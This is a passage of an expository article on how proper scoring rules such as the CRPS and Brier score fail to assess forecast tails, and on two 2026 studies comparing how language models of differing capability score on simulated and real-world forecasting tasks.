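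### Why a good score does not guarantee the right tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible and still have the wrong kind of tail.

Suppose again that A is the true distribution. A forecaster reports a mixture of 99% A and 1% of the earlier Student's t distribution, which has the same centre and 80% interval as A but a power-law tail. The CRPS penalty is 0.0000025, compared with a best possible score of 2.82, and the log score penalty is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But the mixture puts the chance of more than 100 thousand deaths at about 1 in 125,000, compared with less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ under A.

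If someone's losses grow with the square of the number of deaths, their expected loss is finite under A and infinite under the mixture. Taleb warns about this kind of payoff. Reducing the 1% to 0.001% makes the CRPS penalty a million times smaller, but the expected loss remains infinite. Given unlimited data, a strictly proper score still ranks A first, but the theorem shows that a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee a nearly correct tail.

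A scorer might instead ask forecasters how heavy the tail is, as measured by the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function can make the true index the uniquely best answer. Suppose one did. For a light-tailed distribution, the answer "light" would then have a better expected score than "heavy" by some fixed margin. Mixing in a tiny share of a heavy-tailed distribution makes the mixture heavy-tailed, so "heavy" becomes the true answer. But expected scores change only in proportion to the share, so if it is small enough, "light" still scores better.

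Some quantities that have no scoring function of their own can still be scored indirectly. The variance, for example, can be calculated from the mean and the mean square, which both have scoring functions. But Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of quantities that have scoring functions determines the tail index.

### Checking the calibration of the tail

The main reply to this result is to check the tail separately. Allen, Koh, Segers and Ziegel proposed such a check in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024). It compares forecasts and outcomes above a high threshold in two ways:

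- **How often outcomes pass the threshold.** The scorer divides the share of outcomes above it by the average forecast probability of passing it. If A is true and the threshold is 25 thousand, the ratio is 1 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.03 for the alarmist.
- **How far they pass it.** For each outcome above the threshold, the scorer computes the PIT using only the part of the forecast above the threshold. The values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. B expects outcomes above 25 thousand to exceed it by 5.3 thousand on average, but under A they exceed it by only 1.9 thousand, so B's values would cluster near 0.

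The second check looks only at extreme outcomes, but the alarmist cannot exploit this because the first check uses every case.

Separate checks can reveal errors in the tail that an average score hides, but only as far out as the data reach. Suppose outcomes follow the mixture above but a forecaster reports A. The chance of more than 25 thousand deaths is 2.30% under the mixture and 2.28% under A, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample. The chance of more than 40 thousand is about 300 times as high under the mixture as under A, but such an outcome would occur only about once in 11,000 forecasts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise cautions that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

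### Do yes/no scores and distribution scores pick the same winners?

Two Forecasting Research Institute studies of language models offer evidence on whether a forecaster who does well on threshold questions also gives good distributions. Both rank the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and report rank correlations between a model's capability and its forecasting performance. The correlation is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

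In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (May 2026) reported that whether more capable models forecast better depends on the type of question. They used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build competing empires. They stopped each game, gave the models a written report on it, and asked about its future. More capable models did better on yes/no questions, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. When the models gave five quantiles for a quantity, the correlation under the CRPS was +0.67 at the nearest horizon but −0.42 at the furthest, where more capable models did worse.

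The questions' format doesn't explain the difference. For the four quantities that often fall during a game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), Merrill and colleagues converted the quantiles into yes/no probabilities of exceeding a typical outcome. The same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

Merrill and colleagues then tried to isolate the cause with simulated epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of rising infections, as numbers without labels, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. An intervention later cut transmission, and the epidemic declined. The correlation under the CRPS was −0.62. In a control, the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, and the correlation was +0.61. An appendix describes the control as showing no relationship, which conflicts with the main text, but neither version shows a reversal. They conclude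 that the reversal requires accelerating growth followed by a break.

Real data showed a similar pattern. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for American house prices before the crash and −0.59 for hyperinflations. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the growth had ended, so the results can't show how often the problem arises. Their broadest real-world test used weekly case counts from 1,339 measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead. It did not reverse for influenza, which overshoots less.

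#### Why the two scores disagree

The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores over all thresholds, including any that weren't tested, so it can disagree with the Brier score at every threshold tested. On the measles data at 16 weeks, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from the 10% to the 90% quantile of the outcomes. Capability correlated with better Brier scores at all nine (+0.28 to +0.55) but with a worse CRPS (−0.40). The difference must come from thresholds outside that range, and those far above it can contribute most.

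Suppose an outbreak produces 1,000 cases and a model's 90% quantile is 1 million. The model gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding every threshold between 1,000 and 1 million, so its Brier score is at least 0.01 at each one. That penalty is tiny for a single yes/no question, but adding it up over all 999,000 thresholds gives a CRPS of at least 9,990 cases. A model that predicted no cases would have a CRPS of only 1,000.

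Merrill and colleagues trace the reversal to the 90% quantile. In the game, the correlation between capability and pinball loss at that quantile, signed so that positive means more capable models did better, fell from +0.78 at the nearest horizon to −0.57 at the furthest. The correlation for the 10% quantile changed little. Their explanation is that more capable models detect accelerating growth and extend it further, so their upper quantiles are much too high when the growth stops. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast of Brazil's hyperinflation included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but its median was about seven million times the eventual value.

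A few absurd forecasts could produce the same pattern, but an experiment with two sizes of Llama 3.1 suggests that the problem is broader. Merrill and colleagues compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used 10 sampled continuations per epidemic instead of quantiles. At 210 days, post-training made the CRPS at least ten times worse for 41% of epidemics with the smaller model and 63% with the larger one. The straight-line control had no such cases.

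The measles result is more fragile. Some models' average CRPS exceeded 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models averaged about 400. Two of those three are the same model under different names. Without the three, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which is not statistically significant. Averaging CRPS in raw case counts also gives large outbreaks the most weight.

### A benchmark with a thousand replays

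In November 2026 the same three researchers and a fourth published a benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), and found the opposite relationship. They tested 24 models on three simulators: the city-building game Micropolis, the epidemic model Starsim, and FreeCiv. They ran the simulator forward 1,000 times from each stopping point, with different random numbers each time.

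The replays give the true probability of each event in the simulation, which real data cannot provide. They can also be used to compute an excess score, which subtracts the score of the replay distribution's own quantiles from the forecast's score to remove the irreducible part. Some of the excess may still be unavoidable, because a model is given only a written report, while the replays start from the game's full state.

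More capable models gave better distributions on all three simulators. The correlations between capability and forecast quality under the CRPS were +0.59 in FreeCiv, +0.82 in Micropolis and +0.75 for epidemics without vaccination. The FreeCiv correlation was positive at every horizon. Yes/no forecasts in FreeCiv had weaker correlations, +0.18 for events with a probability between 5% and 95% and +0.34 for rarer ones, and neither was clearly different from zero.

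These correlations describe how the models rank relative to each other and don't measure how good their forecasts are. In FreeCiv, a simple forecast that assumed the changes seen in the other games had an average excess score of 0.07, while the best language model did worse, at 0.40. The simple forecast had an advantage, though, because the models saw only one game.

The benchmark also tests rare events without creating the forecaster's dilemma. Lee and colleagues selected tail questions by their true probability, above 0% and up to 5%, rather than by whether the event happened. This avoids rewarding exaggerated forecasts but introduces a milder bias toward low ones. A forecaster who assigned 5% to every tail question would have beaten every model in both games, partly because the selection had already excluded likelier events. In FreeCiv, the models gave the rare events average probabilities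 of 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%. Models that generally gave low probabilities did well on the tail questions and badly on the others, so the two rankings of the 24 models had a correlation of −0.70. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on the tail questions and 22nd on the others.

Lee and colleagues also checked how often outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 75% quantile, which should happen at most 25% of the time. It happened 55.8% of the time in FreeCiv, 150 turns ahead, and 82.3% of the time on the measles data from the May paper, 20 weeks ahead. On the measles data, all 28 models had a rate above 25%.

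### Comparing the two studies

The November paper doesn't cite the May paper, so readers have to work out for themselves how the results fit together.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 29, with a capability index of 114 to 155 | 24, with an index of 131 to 162 |
| FreeCiv outcomes | one continuation of each of 55 games | 1,000 replays of each of 8 games |
| FreeCiv quantiles | 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% |
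| Information about the epidemics | 60 unlabelled daily counts | the disease's parameters and its course so far |
| Correlation under the CRPS, FreeCiv | −0.42 at the furthest horizon | +0.59 |
| Correlation under the CRPS, epidemics | −0.62 | +0.75 |

The two papers' measles findings are compatible, although the May paper reports that more capable models set their upper quantiles too high and the November paper finds upper quantiles too low. An appendix to the May paper also shows upper quantiles that were too low, with only 21% of measles outcomes falling below the models' 90% quantile at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to the correct 90%, and their distributions were wider. Upper quantiles can be too low in most outbreaks and far too high in a few, and those few can dominate an average CRPS because it adds up errors measured in numbers of cases. Average CRPS can therefore lead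 to a different conclusion about the same forecasts than a count of how often outcomes exceed a quantile.

However, this weakens the May paper's explanation for why capable models lose, which is that the outcome stays low in routine outbreaks and the 90% quantile is far above it. If 79% of outcomes exceeded that quantile, such outbreaks are a minority in the measles data. The more common fault is overprecision, which people and models also show in other tests.

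Differences in what the models were told may explain the epidemic results too. In the November test, the report stated how the disease spread, how long people stayed infectious and that the population was 5,000, so a model could work out that the epidemic would run out of people to infect. In the May test, the models had to guess that a run of rising numbers would start to fall, and nothing in the prompt limited how high a forecast could go. The May paper's results show that such information matters. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. But naming the country did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

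The FreeCiv results are the hardest to reconcile, since the game is the same and the signs are opposite. Some of the differences in scoring can be ruled out:

- Subtracting the best attainable score takes the same amount from every model, so it can't change their order.
- The November paper divides each score by a typical range for that kind of question, so that large quantities don't dominate. The May paper found a correlation of −0.49 on the four quantities that can fall even after a similar adjustment.
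- Asking one question at a time instead of up to 20 left the November correlation almost unchanged, at +0.61.

The choice of questions could explain more. In the May test, the strongest reversal was for a civilisation's treasury, which lost more than 40% of its peak value in 91% of the games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation for the remaining quantities that can fall was −0.26 and no longer statistically significant. The November distribution questions don't include the treasury, and 240 of the 300 are about counts that rarely or never fall, such as cities captured or technologies known. In the May test, more capable models tended to give slightly better distributions for the two quantities of this kind. Most quantities in the November games also grew strongly, which favours models that extend growth further.

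This explanation is an inference that neither paper tests. The models also changed between the studies, with only nine appearing in both, and the most capable model in the May test would have ranked eighth in November. Newer models may be better at anticipating that growth will stop.

The papers also describe the measles data inconsistently. The May paper presents the outbreaks as a natural sample, not selected by severity. The November paper calls the same cohort a selected, retrospective test, because the researchers kept only sufficiently large outbreaks and used the complete season to choose starting points before the peak. Starting before the peak makes cases more likely to rise after the forecast, so part of the 82.3% may come from the selection. A forecaster in real time wouldn't know that the peak was still ahead.

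Merrill and colleagues recommend that anyone testing language models on threshold questions also report a score for the whole distribution, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. A threshold-weighted CRPS would meet this recommendation and let the scorer decide how much absurd forecasts count. In the simulated epidemics, the larger Llama model's average CRPS after post-training was about 4 × 10¹⁶ infections, even after removing the highest and lowest tenth of cases, although no simulated population exceeded 1 million. Setting the weight to zero above the population would cap the penalty for any one forecast at 1 million, and the remaining differences in score would reflect errors about possible outcomes.
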